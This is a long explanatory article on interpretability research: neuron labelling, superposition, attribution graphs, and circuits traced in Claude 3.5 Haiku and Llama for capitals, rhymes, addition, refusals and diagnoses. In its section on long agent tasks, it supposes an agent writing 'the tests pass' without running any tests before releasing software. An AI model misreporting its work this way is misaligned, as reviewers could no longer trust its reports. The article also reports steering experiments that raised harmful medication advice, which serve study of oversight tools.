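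They first set the least active 92.2% of neurons in the chosen experts to zero, in every layer and for each token. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. A neuron's strongest activity therefore accounts for most of its effect on the model's predictions, and a label that covers only this range may be good enough. Still, Bushnaq's warning about sparse autoencoders applies here too, because a small rise in a good model's loss can cancel the gains from a great deal of training.

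Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier parts of a circuit activate each neuron and which later parts use its output, and grouped similar cases into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

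- A judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's activity token by token where that activity is high. Putting the simulated activity in place of the real one recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, out of the damage that was possible to restore. If ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that was restorable, the simulation would restore about 0.006.
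- A model wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because random text is an easy comparison. Hardly any of it has anything to do with a given neuron. Suppose a neuron responds only to Colorado but is described as responding to "western American states". Few random passages mention any western state, so the judge would score well with the wrong description. Passages about Utah would reveal the mistake. False alarms are also a problem when a neuron rarely fires. If it fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the others, there will be about 50 false alarms for every real case.

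The simulation test is more demanding, because a vague description would give the wrong activity on individual tokens and make the model's predictions worse. It also measures whether the description captures the part of the neuron's behaviour that affects the output, which is what a reviewer cares about.

### What a neuron adds

Most labels describe the text that makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, looked instead at what a neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct raises the score of "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when the prompt is a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, since passwords and the Bible have little in common,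 but its effect on the output is the same in both cases.

The neuron's automatic label doesn't mention John, so a reviewer who read only the label would miss why the neuron is in the circuit. The reviewer would also need to check the sign of the neuron's activity. The neuron raises the score of "John" when its activity is negative, because it then adds the opposite of its fixed list of numbers. Someone who looked up the list without checking the sign would conclude that the neuron lowers the score.

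Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still add one concept in one sentence and a different concept in another, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have only one use. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were spread over many neurons, and the researchers usually had to change many of them to make the model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represented related concepts, so the spread didn't make the facts unreadable.

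These results depend partly on a tool called the J-lens, which translates a model's internal activity into words. It measures how small changes at an inner layer affect the output, then averages these effects over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. They have built an improved version, and the 1% figure could change with a better lens.

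### Was superposition a mistake?

Cammarata draws a much bigger conclusion from this kind of evidence. In an essay he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that researchers, himself included, misread the classic examples of superposition. When he retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its structure, keeping its size and training data the same, almost all of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

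One proposal is that neurons acquire meanings in sequence, each growing out of the last. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call it polysemantic, but its history explains the grouping. Superposition predicts mostly arbitrary groupings, so researchers can test the two theories against each other.

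In early audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how much weak activity is counted and on what counts as a single thing. They also depend on the tool. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs until he noticed that it was often detecting that "boat" would come next. The tool had missed this because it only looked at earlier words.

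That example supports his view, but it also shows how easily a sympathetic reader can find a connection after the fact. Most people who hadn't watched the neuron develop would consider "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. Researchers could guard against this by giving judges some groups of texts from a single neuron and some mixed from several, without saying which are which. If the judges also found a common theme in most of the mixed groups, the 90% would mean little.

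### The replies to Goodfire

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test of switching off weak neurons in 23 open models. The forum post fixes the allowed rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measures how many neurons each model needs to stay within it. Larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell:

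| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's own figure also looks less impressive under this test. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but left the shared expert untouched. When inneratom-ai also counted the shared expert, the share of active neurons kept rose to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12%.

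The test measures how many neurons a model needs to predict every kind of text almost as well as before, so neither set of numbers is the size of a circuit. A reviewer checking one disputed answer needs only the neurons that affected it. The 200 neurons for verb agreement are therefore compatible with the 286,000 in the table. The table does show, however, that a large model uses more than a handful of neurons at a time.

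The post also gives a reason why experts might look more specialised than they are. A neuron in an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends to that expert, and a neuron that gets a narrow range of text will look specialised whatever it does. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The post doesn't include this check for the model that Goodfire studied, where the router depends much less on which token it receives.

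testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another forum post, asks which texts Goodfire's results rest on. It lists kinds of input that could break a description, including nonsense text, puzzles whose rules appear only in the prompt, system prompts, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Reviewers will often care most about jailbreaks, and a label that works on ordinary web pages may fail on them. Like Barez and colleagues, the post would judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict the model's behaviour, and it asks for better predictions than the prompt alone allows. Guessing that a neuron for Colorado is active in a sentence about Denver doesn't meet that standard.

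### Connections that do nothing

Even perfectly readable parts can have misleading connections, because the residual stream has fewer entries than the model has concepts to store. In the example with three concepts in two numbers, A and B were unrelated, yet checking for B when only A was present gave −0.5 instead of 0. Researchers call such a connection an interference weight if it is useless or harmful to the model.

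Turner and colleagues found a misleading connection in a trained model. They took a transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters, replaced its MLP with a transcoder, and calculated the direct connection between every pair of parts, about 331 million in total. When the model spells ACETYLCHOLINE, it has to follow the token "IN" with "E". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" led to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model outweighed this connection, so it had little effect on the model's performance. Someone who explained the model by listing its strongest connections would still have listed this one first for "IN".

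To find such connections, Turner and colleagues measured how much each one changed the model's predictions and whether removing it raised or lowered the loss. The size of a connection was a poor guide to either. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the predictions raised the loss by about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss), and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But they estimate that tens of percent of the connections help, which is still tens of millions to read in a single-layer model.

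Interference is less of a problem for a graph of one prompt, which includes only the parts that were active and counts their actual effect. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say that avoiding interference was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. A reviewer who wants to understand one decision can worry less about it than a regulator who wants a general rule such as "this neuron always activates that one".

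The tidy neurons that Cammarata describes can also interfere with one another. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 14,336 neurons in each layer all write to the same 4,096 entries of the stream, so each neuron could have one clear function and still have accidental connections to many others.

### From a list of neurons to an explanation

Neurons are now a reasonable place to start tracing a modern language model. Tracing them doesn't require a second model or produce error nodes, and two researchers who trace the same model get the same neurons. Neurons may also be useful in practice, since Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that they help an auditor find hidden behaviours. Learned features are still useful when they capture a concept that no single neuron represents.

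An accurate list of neurons can still fail to explain what the model did. For example, a model should continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does". Suppose the circuit has 50 neurons for singular nouns and 50 for plural nouns, all correctly labelled. A reader can see from the labels that the model registered both "athlete" and "managers", but not how it matched the verb to "athlete", which is the step that would have gone wrong if it had answered "do". To explain that step, the reader would need to know which word each neuron responded to, how the attention heads moved the information, and why the singular neurons affected the output more than the plural ones.

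Tigges and colleagues' simulation test could be extended to check this. Researchers could replace the activity of all 200 neurons in the agreement circuit at once, instead of just one, with activity predicted from their descriptions, and see whether the model still chose the right verb. If it did, the descriptions would together contain what the model needs from those neurons. But 200 descriptions would still be too many to read as an explanation. Arora and colleagues call this the main limitation of their circuits, and say the field needs better ways to group neurons and describe the groups.

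## What do the published circuits show?

Two studies traced how a model answers the question about Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues used learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Arora and colleagues used neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Both found that the model identifies Texas as an intermediate step before answering "Austin". The Haiku study also traced more complicated behaviours, such as writing a rhyme or declining to answer, and its circuits explain some of these behaviours much better than others.

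### Dallas in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and traced how it produced the next word, "Austin". Their transcoder had 30 million features. The researchers labelled the features in the graph and sorted them by hand into supernodes, which are groups of features that play a similar role and share one label.

In the resulting diagram, the Dallas supernode activates the Texas supernode. The supernode for the word "capital" activates another called "say a capital", which makes the model more likely to name a capital city. Texas and "say a capital" then both activate "say Austin". There is also a shortcut that reaches Austin without going through Texas, so the model seems to have memorised the answer as well as working it out.

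The researchers tested the diagram on the real model by suppressing one supernode at a time, setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual activity. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not the Texas features. When they suppressed "say a capital" itself, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

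Changes in Haiku's answers are better evidence for the graph than changes inside the model. The researchers' technique blocks all indirect effects up to a chosen layer, so the results in those layers agree with the graph by construction. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to the output. They also chose the labels and groups before measuring effects, so they couldn't rename a group afterwards to fit the results.

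In a stricter test, the researchers traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas to find a set of California features. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so the shortcut to Austin should still have been working, but it was too weak to keep the old answer. Some swaps needed a stronger intervention, and in those cases the new place wasn't a US state.

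### The same question in Llama

Each of the 257 neurons that Arora and colleagues traced for the Dallas question already had a description, which a language model had written from texts that activate it. The researchers read the descriptions and picked 23 neurons, which fell into six groups like those in Haiku. They then multiplied each group's activity by values between −4 and 4:

| Group | Neurons | Layers | What the descriptions mention | Did steering change the top answer? |
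|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Houston; places in Texas | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Texas | Yes, to capitals of other states |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | "state" in English and other languages; statehood | No |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | "capital" in English and other languages; Washington, D.C. | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | capitals | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | for one neuron, words ending in "un" | Yes |

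The Dallas neurons are in the earliest layers, followed by the Texas neurons and then the Austin neurons, which fits a two-step calculation. The changes in the answer also fit the names of the groups, but those names are only approximate. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, so "Dallas" describes its role on this prompt better than its general behaviour. The "state" group passed the tracing cutoff but made no difference to the top answer, perhaps because "Dallas" and "capital" are enough to determine it.

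The match with Haiku is weaker evidence than it looks because Arora and colleagues already knew the six groups from the earlier study and chose the 9% of traced neurons whose descriptions were particularly meaningful. Someone looking for Texas in 257 descriptions will probably find some related to it. The steering results are harder to dismiss, although the researchers show selected steering strengths for each group.

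They also steered a single neuron on all 50 of their questions about capitals. This neuron is the most influential in the "say a capital" group, and its description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Setting its activity between zero and double its original value could change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions, so that the model gave the result of the first step instead of the second. There would be no particular reason for a model that had only memorised "Austin" to answer "Texas" instead, although a state is an easy wrong answer because the question mentions one.

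The same team, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, later repeated the experiment with software that sorts the neurons into 64 groups and a language model that names them. This removes the worry about hand-picking. They switched off one group at a time on three questions and recorded the probability of each answer. The table gives the probability of the right one:

| Group switched off | Austin | Sacramento | Atlanta |
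|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated group, about Warwick | 96.9% | 94.5% | 33.6% |
| "Capital city first token" | at most 0.2% | at most 0.5% | at most 0.2% |
| The group for a city in that state | 52.7% | 89.1% | 5.5% |
| "State name bias" | 94.1% | 74.2% | 43.6% |

Switching off the "capital city first token" group made the model name the state on all three questions, with a probability of 93.4% for Texas, 87.1% for California and 96.5% for Georgia. None of the other 24 groups tested on the Dallas question changed the top answer by itself.

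The step from city to state is less consistent. Without the "Dallas Texas" group, the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, and most of the lost probability went to "Oklahoma" (possibly the start of "Oklahoma City") and "Atlanta". This would be expected if the model were still looking up a capital but had lost some of the information about the state. On the California question, removing the corresponding group had little effect, so the model must have had other ways to identify the state.

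Llama apparently gets the Atlanta question wrong. It preferred "Georgia" whichever group the researchers switched off, except the "state name bias" group. Without that group, "Atlanta" led by 43.6% to 34.0%. A reviewer would want this kind of finding because it points to a cause of an error. But switching off the same group also cut the probability of "Sacramento" by about 20 percentage points, so the group can't simply be a fault to remove.

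Arora and colleagues also ran the software on Qwen3 32B, a model with four times as many parameters. Visitors to the public website Neuronpedia can now run similar tests on a smaller scale. Its *Graph Updates* shows how to suppress two steps of the Dallas circuit in the browser and links to a graph for Qwen3-4B.

### A rhyme chosen a line ahead

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, writing most of the line before choosing a word that fit and rhymed.

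The candidates also affected the words in between. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features activated other features that are typically active before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different transition that suited "habit".

To find out when the model chooses the last word, the researchers suppressed the features for both candidate words and activated a feature for "green", found in another poem. They tried this at each token in turn, and the last word changed only when they did it at the line break.

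They then planted "green" or "rabbit" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended its line with the planted word 70% of the time. After an opening line that ended in "light", Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme, so the planted word had overridden the rhyme. One of the lines shown for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

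These experiments show that Haiku can write towards a word researchers have planted, but they are weaker evidence of how often it plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or Haiku may not have planned.

The result also depends on which feature the researchers plant. A note on Transformer Circuits Thread compares two features that both seem to mean "green". One feeds into features for the numerical colour codes that programmers use, while the other feeds into features for colour names in several languages and one that makes the model say "green". A researcher who knew only that both were "green" features could easily pick the wrong one to plant in a poem.

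### Addition in unexpected places

Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate, near 92, with a last digit of 5 from a feature for "6 plus 9". In one conversation, Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1, but when the researchers traced its answer there, they found the same features.

The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active in texts that contain no plus sign. In one table of astronomical measurements, each observation lasts 38 or 39 minutes. The feature is active where the model has to predict that an observation starting at minute 6 will end at minute 45. It is also active in a column of rising costs and in academic citations.

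Lindsey and colleagues ran their intervention on a citation for an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to supply the year, 1995. The circuit combines the volume number with features related to when the journal began. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. They could not explain how the model detects that a citation calls for addition.

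The model can also use the same features for one step of a longer calculation. In the prompt (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards saying "9". Other features represent the multiplication still to come, and the model uses the 9 to reach 27. A label such as "adds 4 and 5" would be accurate in both cases, but a reader couldn't tell from it whether 9 is the final answer.

Arora and colleagues found similar parts among Llama's neurons, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each of the ten possible last digits, they found a neuron whose attribution score separates sums ending in that digit from the rest. Given one sum that ends in the digit and one that doesn't, the neuron's score puts them in the expected order at least 90% of the time. They also found a neuron that tracks whether the sum is odd or even. Earlier researchers had found such neurons in Llama's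 MLPs, and the new result is that these neurons contribute to the answer.

### Declining to answer

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku generates an apology stating that it has no record of him. The circuit suggests that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks something, and that a familiar name suppresses them. For Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the group, and Haiku outputs "Basketball".

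When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing these features on the Jordan question sometimes produced words like "Underspecified". According to the diagram, activating the "unknown name" features should make Haiku decline to answer about Jordan, but it did not. The other interventions needed activity far above normal levels. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

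Even a partial circuit can explain a mistake. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. The graph showed weak activity in the features for familiar people and known answers. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to turn off Haiku's default refusal, although the model had not learned the title of any paper he wrote. When the researchers strongly suppressed those features, Haiku declined to answer. When asked about a less famous researcher, Josh Batson, it declined without any suppression, and the features were inactive.

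Refusing a dangerous request involves other features. Haiku will write an advertisement for bleach or for ammonia, but it refuses to advertise cleaning with both, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Across 200 harmful prompts, Lindsey and colleagues found several dozen features that repeatedly influenced refusals. These features fell into several loose groups, so refusal seems to depend on more than a single "harmful" feature.

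### A diagnosis

One Haiku circuit comes close to what a doctor might ask for. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked which other symptom to check for, Haiku suggested visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous pregnancy condition that the prompt didn't name.

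In the graph, the patient's details activated features for preeclampsia, with pregnancy contributing most and blood pressure next. The preeclampsia features then activated features for further symptoms, including visual disturbances. A weaker set of features represented disorders of the bile ducts and gallbladder. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku asked instead about decreased appetite, which fits those disorders. A doctor could follow this explanation and dispute it.

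In a less clear case, a 45-year-old man had become increasingly tired and breathless over a month, and his ankles swelled in the evenings. Haiku asked about chest pain. The swelling and breathlessness activated features for heart failure, as they should. But features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, also contributed to the answer, though they received little input from any of the listed symptoms. Asking about chest pain helps tell the two conditions apart. The researchers couldn't determine from the graph whether Haiku asked for that reason or was influenced by the danger of coronary syndrome, which a doctor would need to know to judge whether its reasoning was sound.

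Lindsey and colleagues describe these as simple textbook cases and warn against relying on the method for medical decisions without an expert. In other examples, they found many rules of thumb operating at once, some medically sounder than others.

### One token on one prompt

Anthropic's researchers chose these cases because the method worked on them, and they call the sample biased. They report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they say the figure is hard to pin down. Even in the published cases, they write, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and the diagrams are subjective simplifications of larger graphs. The model they studied, Haiku, dates from October 2024 and is now two years old.

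Readable graphs in a quarter of cases might be enough for research, since one clear case can prove that a mechanism exists. But a reviewer usually can't choose which case to examine. If someone disputes a loan decision and the graph for that decision is unreadable, a clear graph for another applicant is little help.

Each graph also covers just one output token on one prompt, and small changes in the prompt can change what the graph contains. The researchers asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In the diagrams they drew, 27 features belonged to supernodes shared by the three languages. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs. A feature missing from a graph may still have been active but fallen below the pruning cutoff, so a reviewer comparing two graphs could mistake its absence for a difference in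 how the model handled the two prompts.

### Tasks that run to thousands of tokens

An agent working on a programming task may write 20,000 tokens, and each token has its own graph. Reading these graphs would take far longer than computing them. At 257 neurons per graph, they would list over five million neurons, many of them repeats. With the faster code in *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 short addition problems in about six hours on four graphics processors, though long prompts would take more time.

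A trace also can't pass through the model's choice of an earlier word, because once the model has written a word, that word is part of the input. If an agent writes "the tests pass" without having run any tests, and releases the software 3,000 tokens later, a trace from the decision to release might lead back to the words "the tests pass". To find out why the agent wrote them, a reviewer would need another graph that starts from those words. A trace can still reach earlier activity inside the model if later tokens use it, as the one for "rabbit" reached the line break.

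A reviewer would therefore have to pick a few decisive moments and connect their graphs. If the reviewer needed four graphs, and each had an independent one-in-four chance of being informative, all four would be informative about once in 256 attempts. The real chance could be higher, because an easy task might give several clear graphs, or lower, because the one-in-four figure comes from prompts that researchers chose themselves.

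It may be more practical to study one decisive moment across many prompts, then measure its effect on whole answers. Arora and colleagues tried this with a prompt in which a hurried user has five pills left over and can't remember which to take. Llama sometimes recommends taking all five at once. The researchers traced more than 150 variants of the prompt, each from the last token before the reply, and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. Then they steered each group on the original prompt and had the model write 50 replies.

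Without steering, 28% of the replies gave harmful advice. Switching off a group that responds to the word "pills" raised this to 88%, and doubling one that responds to "ridiculous", the user's word for earlier advice, raised it to 90%. Activity at the start can therefore shape a whole reply. Steering also raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 21% in the "pills" test and to 13% in the "ridiculous" test. The harm rates depend on which language model judged the replies. An earlier study with a different judge put the unsteered rate at 5.5%.

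The method requires a known starting point. Here the starting point was easy to find because the dangerous advice came in the first sentence of the reply. In a long agent task, the reviewer may not know where the agent made the decision until much of the investigation is over.

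## How is a circuit of hundreds of neurons turned into sentences?

A tracing program produces a list of neurons, token positions and scores. To turn that list into a diagram like the one for Dallas, a researcher usually starts at the answer and works back through the most influential neurons, reading texts that activate each one and grouping those that seem to do the same job. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that this takes one to two hours per graph. At that rate, 1,000 graphs would take one person six months to a year of full-time work.

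Language models now do much of the work of describing neurons in words. A model can mislabel a correctly traced neuron, and thousands of labels are too many to check by hand, so researchers usually test whether a label lets a second model predict the neuron's activity.

### Scoring a label by prediction

This test comes from the OpenAI project that Cammarata started. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, describe the procedure:

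1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and keep the 20 on which the neuron is most active.
2. Show these texts to GPT-4, with the neuron's activity at each token, and ask for a short description. In this role GPT-4 is the explainer.
3. Give the description to GPT-4 again, now as the simulator, with texts that don't show the activity. The simulator predicts the activity at each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activity. It is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 if they are unrelated.

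Suppose a neuron responds to cities in Texas, and we compare two labels on six words:

| Word | Real activity | Predicted from "cities in Texas" | Predicted from "cities" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Houston | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Chicago | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Boston | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| with | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The label "cities in Texas" gets a correlation of 0.99, and "cities" gets 0.49. But if the test text had used ordinary words in place of Chicago and Boston, both labels would have scored 0.99. A label that is too broad scores lower only when the text includes something it wrongly covers.

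Most of GPT-4's labels scored poorly. OpenAI reported that a little over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a label that scored at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons weren't very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models, and people wrote better labels than GPT-4. Today's models write better labels, but researchers still use the same kind of score.

A good score doesn't guarantee a correct label. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two harder tests to GPT-4's labels. The first checked whether a neuron was active on all texts that refer to the labelled concept and on no others. The second changed the neuron's activity to see whether the model used the neuron to represent that concept. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no effect of the kind their labels implied.

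Bills and colleagues had their own stricter score, which puts the simulated activity into the model and measures how much the output changes. It took too much computation to use widely, so they mostly relied on the correlation instead.

The correlation also doesn't measure the neuron's effect on the rest of the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. The label "full stops" would score equally well in both cases, but readers couldn't tell from it how the neuron affected the answer. Similarly, the label of the neuron that raises the score of "John" doesn't describe that effect.

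### Causes far back in the prompt

The texts that activate a neuron most can mislead even about what makes it active. The marked token is where the neuron is active, but the cause may be much earlier in the text. Suppose a neuron is active on "Answer:" whenever the question before it mentioned a place in Texas. An explainer given many texts with "Answer:" marked may write "the word 'Answer'" and miss the connection to Texas.

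In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues measured how common this problem is. They picked 128 random neurons from each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found the web texts on which each was most active, and traced the activity back to the tokens that caused it. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers, and the share they explained fell in later layers.

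A neuron can also affect the prediction made at a later token. More than half of the time, the earliest-layer neuron that contributed most to the next word was at an earlier token, so it had to act through attention heads.

These measurements leave out the marker at the start of every text. In later layers, most of the activity traces back to that marker, probably because attention heads tend to attend to it when nothing else in the text is relevant. Leaving it out is reasonable because it has no meaning for a label to describe, but the results cover only the remaining activity.

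### From neurons to labelled groups

*ADAG* is the software that sorted the Dallas neurons into groups and named them. In place of top-activating texts, it uses what Arora and colleagues call an attribution profile. For each prompt, the profile has two lists:

input(i) = xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ

output(j) = a · ∂ℓⱼ/∂a

Here a is the neuron's activity, xᵢ is the list of numbers for the i-th input token, and ℓⱼ is the logit of the j-th candidate for the next token. The input list divides the neuron's activity among the prompt's tokens, however far back they are. The output list shows how much the neuron raises or lowers each candidate's logit. For example, a neuron at "Answer:" might have an activity of 4, with 3 attributed to "Dallas" and 1 to "state", and might add 1.2 to the logit of "Texas" and 0.5 to that of "Austin".

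The slopes come from the frozen model, so the profile misses the same effects as the trace. If a word mattered only because it changed which tokens an attention head attended to, the input list won't include it.

The software then measures how similar each pair of neurons is. It compares their input lists with cosine similarity, does the same for their output lists, and counts negative values as zero. If the two results are p and q, the similarity of the pair is

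2pq / (p + q)

and the software averages this over all the prompts on which both neurons are in the circuit. Two neurons that respond to the same words (p = 0.9) but have almost unrelated effects (q = 0.1) get 0.18, while an ordinary average would give them 0.5. If one neuron raises the scores that the other lowers, they get 0. This matters for steering, because neurons with opposite effects would partly cancel out if they were in the same group.

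A standard clustering method turns the similarities into groups. With 64 groups on the capitals questions, practically no pair within a group had opposite effects on every candidate, compared with 10 to 23% of pairs when Arora and colleagues applied simpler clustering methods to the same profiles. But the groups are not sharply separated, scoring 0.19 on a common measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1. The researchers also choose the number of groups, so the boundaries shouldn't be taken as part of the model.

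Each group gets two descriptions, one of its inputs and one of its outputs. For the inputs, a version of Llama trained as an explainer writes a description from prompts with the influential words marked, and another version trained as a simulator tries to predict each word's influence from that description. For the outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 does both jobs. It is given how much the group raised or lowered each candidate word, on a scale from −10 to 10, and writes a description, then tries to predict those numbers from the description. The software generates several versions of each description and keeps the one whose predictions correlate best with the actual values. Claude Opus 4.6 then condenses the two descriptions into a label of a few words and writes "not[...]" around it if the group lowers scores.

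Arora and colleagues compared the descriptions with those of one expert, who saw the same information. Both described eight groups that researchers had earlier put together by hand for the Dallas question. These are the average correlations:

| | Expert | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Outputs | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The expert's input descriptions were better for four of the eight groups, and the model's were better for the other four. The model's output descriptions were better for seven groups and tied with the expert's for the eighth.

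The comparison favours the model, though. It had 20 attempts at each description, and Arora and colleagues kept the one that did best on the score they were comparing. The same model also wrote the output descriptions and made the predictions, and it may be good at using its own phrasing. The software scores each description on the prompts it was written from, so a description can gain by listing details of those prompts. Some output descriptions from the full set of capitals questions are mostly lists of states. The result, from one expert and eight groups in one circuit, shows that the model's descriptions are competitive on this score, but not that they are better explanations.

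### When the label and the effect disagree

Ablation is a better test of a group because it doesn't depend on a simulator. On the Dallas question, switching off the groups "capital city first token" or "Dallas Texas" changed the answers roughly as expected from their labels. Switching off "not[southern capitals]" raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%, which also fits, since a group with that label should suppress "Austin".

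Other labels would mislead a reader. In the larger model Qwen3 32B, one group has the label "Sacramento S-capitals", which sounds irrelevant to a question about Dallas. When Arora and colleagues switched the group off, the probability of "Austin" fell from almost 100% to 1%. In their text, they describe it as a broad group for capitals, which fits the result much better than the label.

In the addition problem 18 + 24, the group labeled "first operand echo" seems to make Llama less likely to repeat 18, though the label suggests the opposite. When most of the groups were switched off one at a time, Llama gave the right answer, 42, a probability of about 92% and gave "18" about 7%. Switching off the "first operand echo" group raised the probability of "18" to 24.4%, and doubling it lowered that probability to 0.3%. The label may describe what the group does on average over the 10,000 sums in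 the dataset, or what it does in the frozen model, but neither would help a reader understand this answer.

When Arora and colleagues switched off or doubled any one group of neurons in the addition circuit, the top answer did not change. Many groups have sensible labels, such as "correct even sums" and "sums near 42", and their scores follow the expected patterns across the dataset. But the computation is spread across so many groups that no single label explains the answer.

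The same group can also be given different labels. One table of the Dallas results calls a group "not[Warwick geography]", and another calls it "not[factual answers]". A reader of the first table would probably ignore the group, while a reader of the second might think it suppresses correct answers. Switching it off had almost no effect on "Austin". A reviewer who saw only one of the labels could not tell how arbitrary the choice was.

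### Asking a model to sort the parts

Patel and colleagues tried a much simpler approach, in which a language model reads descriptions of the parts and sorts them. They traced Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, using transcoder features, and did all the labelling with GPT-5 mini. The model first describes each feature from five texts that activate it, plus the words that the feature makes more or less likely. Then it works in three steps:

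1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposes groups and names them.
2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50 and assigns each to a group or leaves it out.
3. It reviews the result, merging groups that mean the same thing and dropping those that seem irrelevant.

A graph of 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents to label, and one with about 585 features costs about 60 cents.

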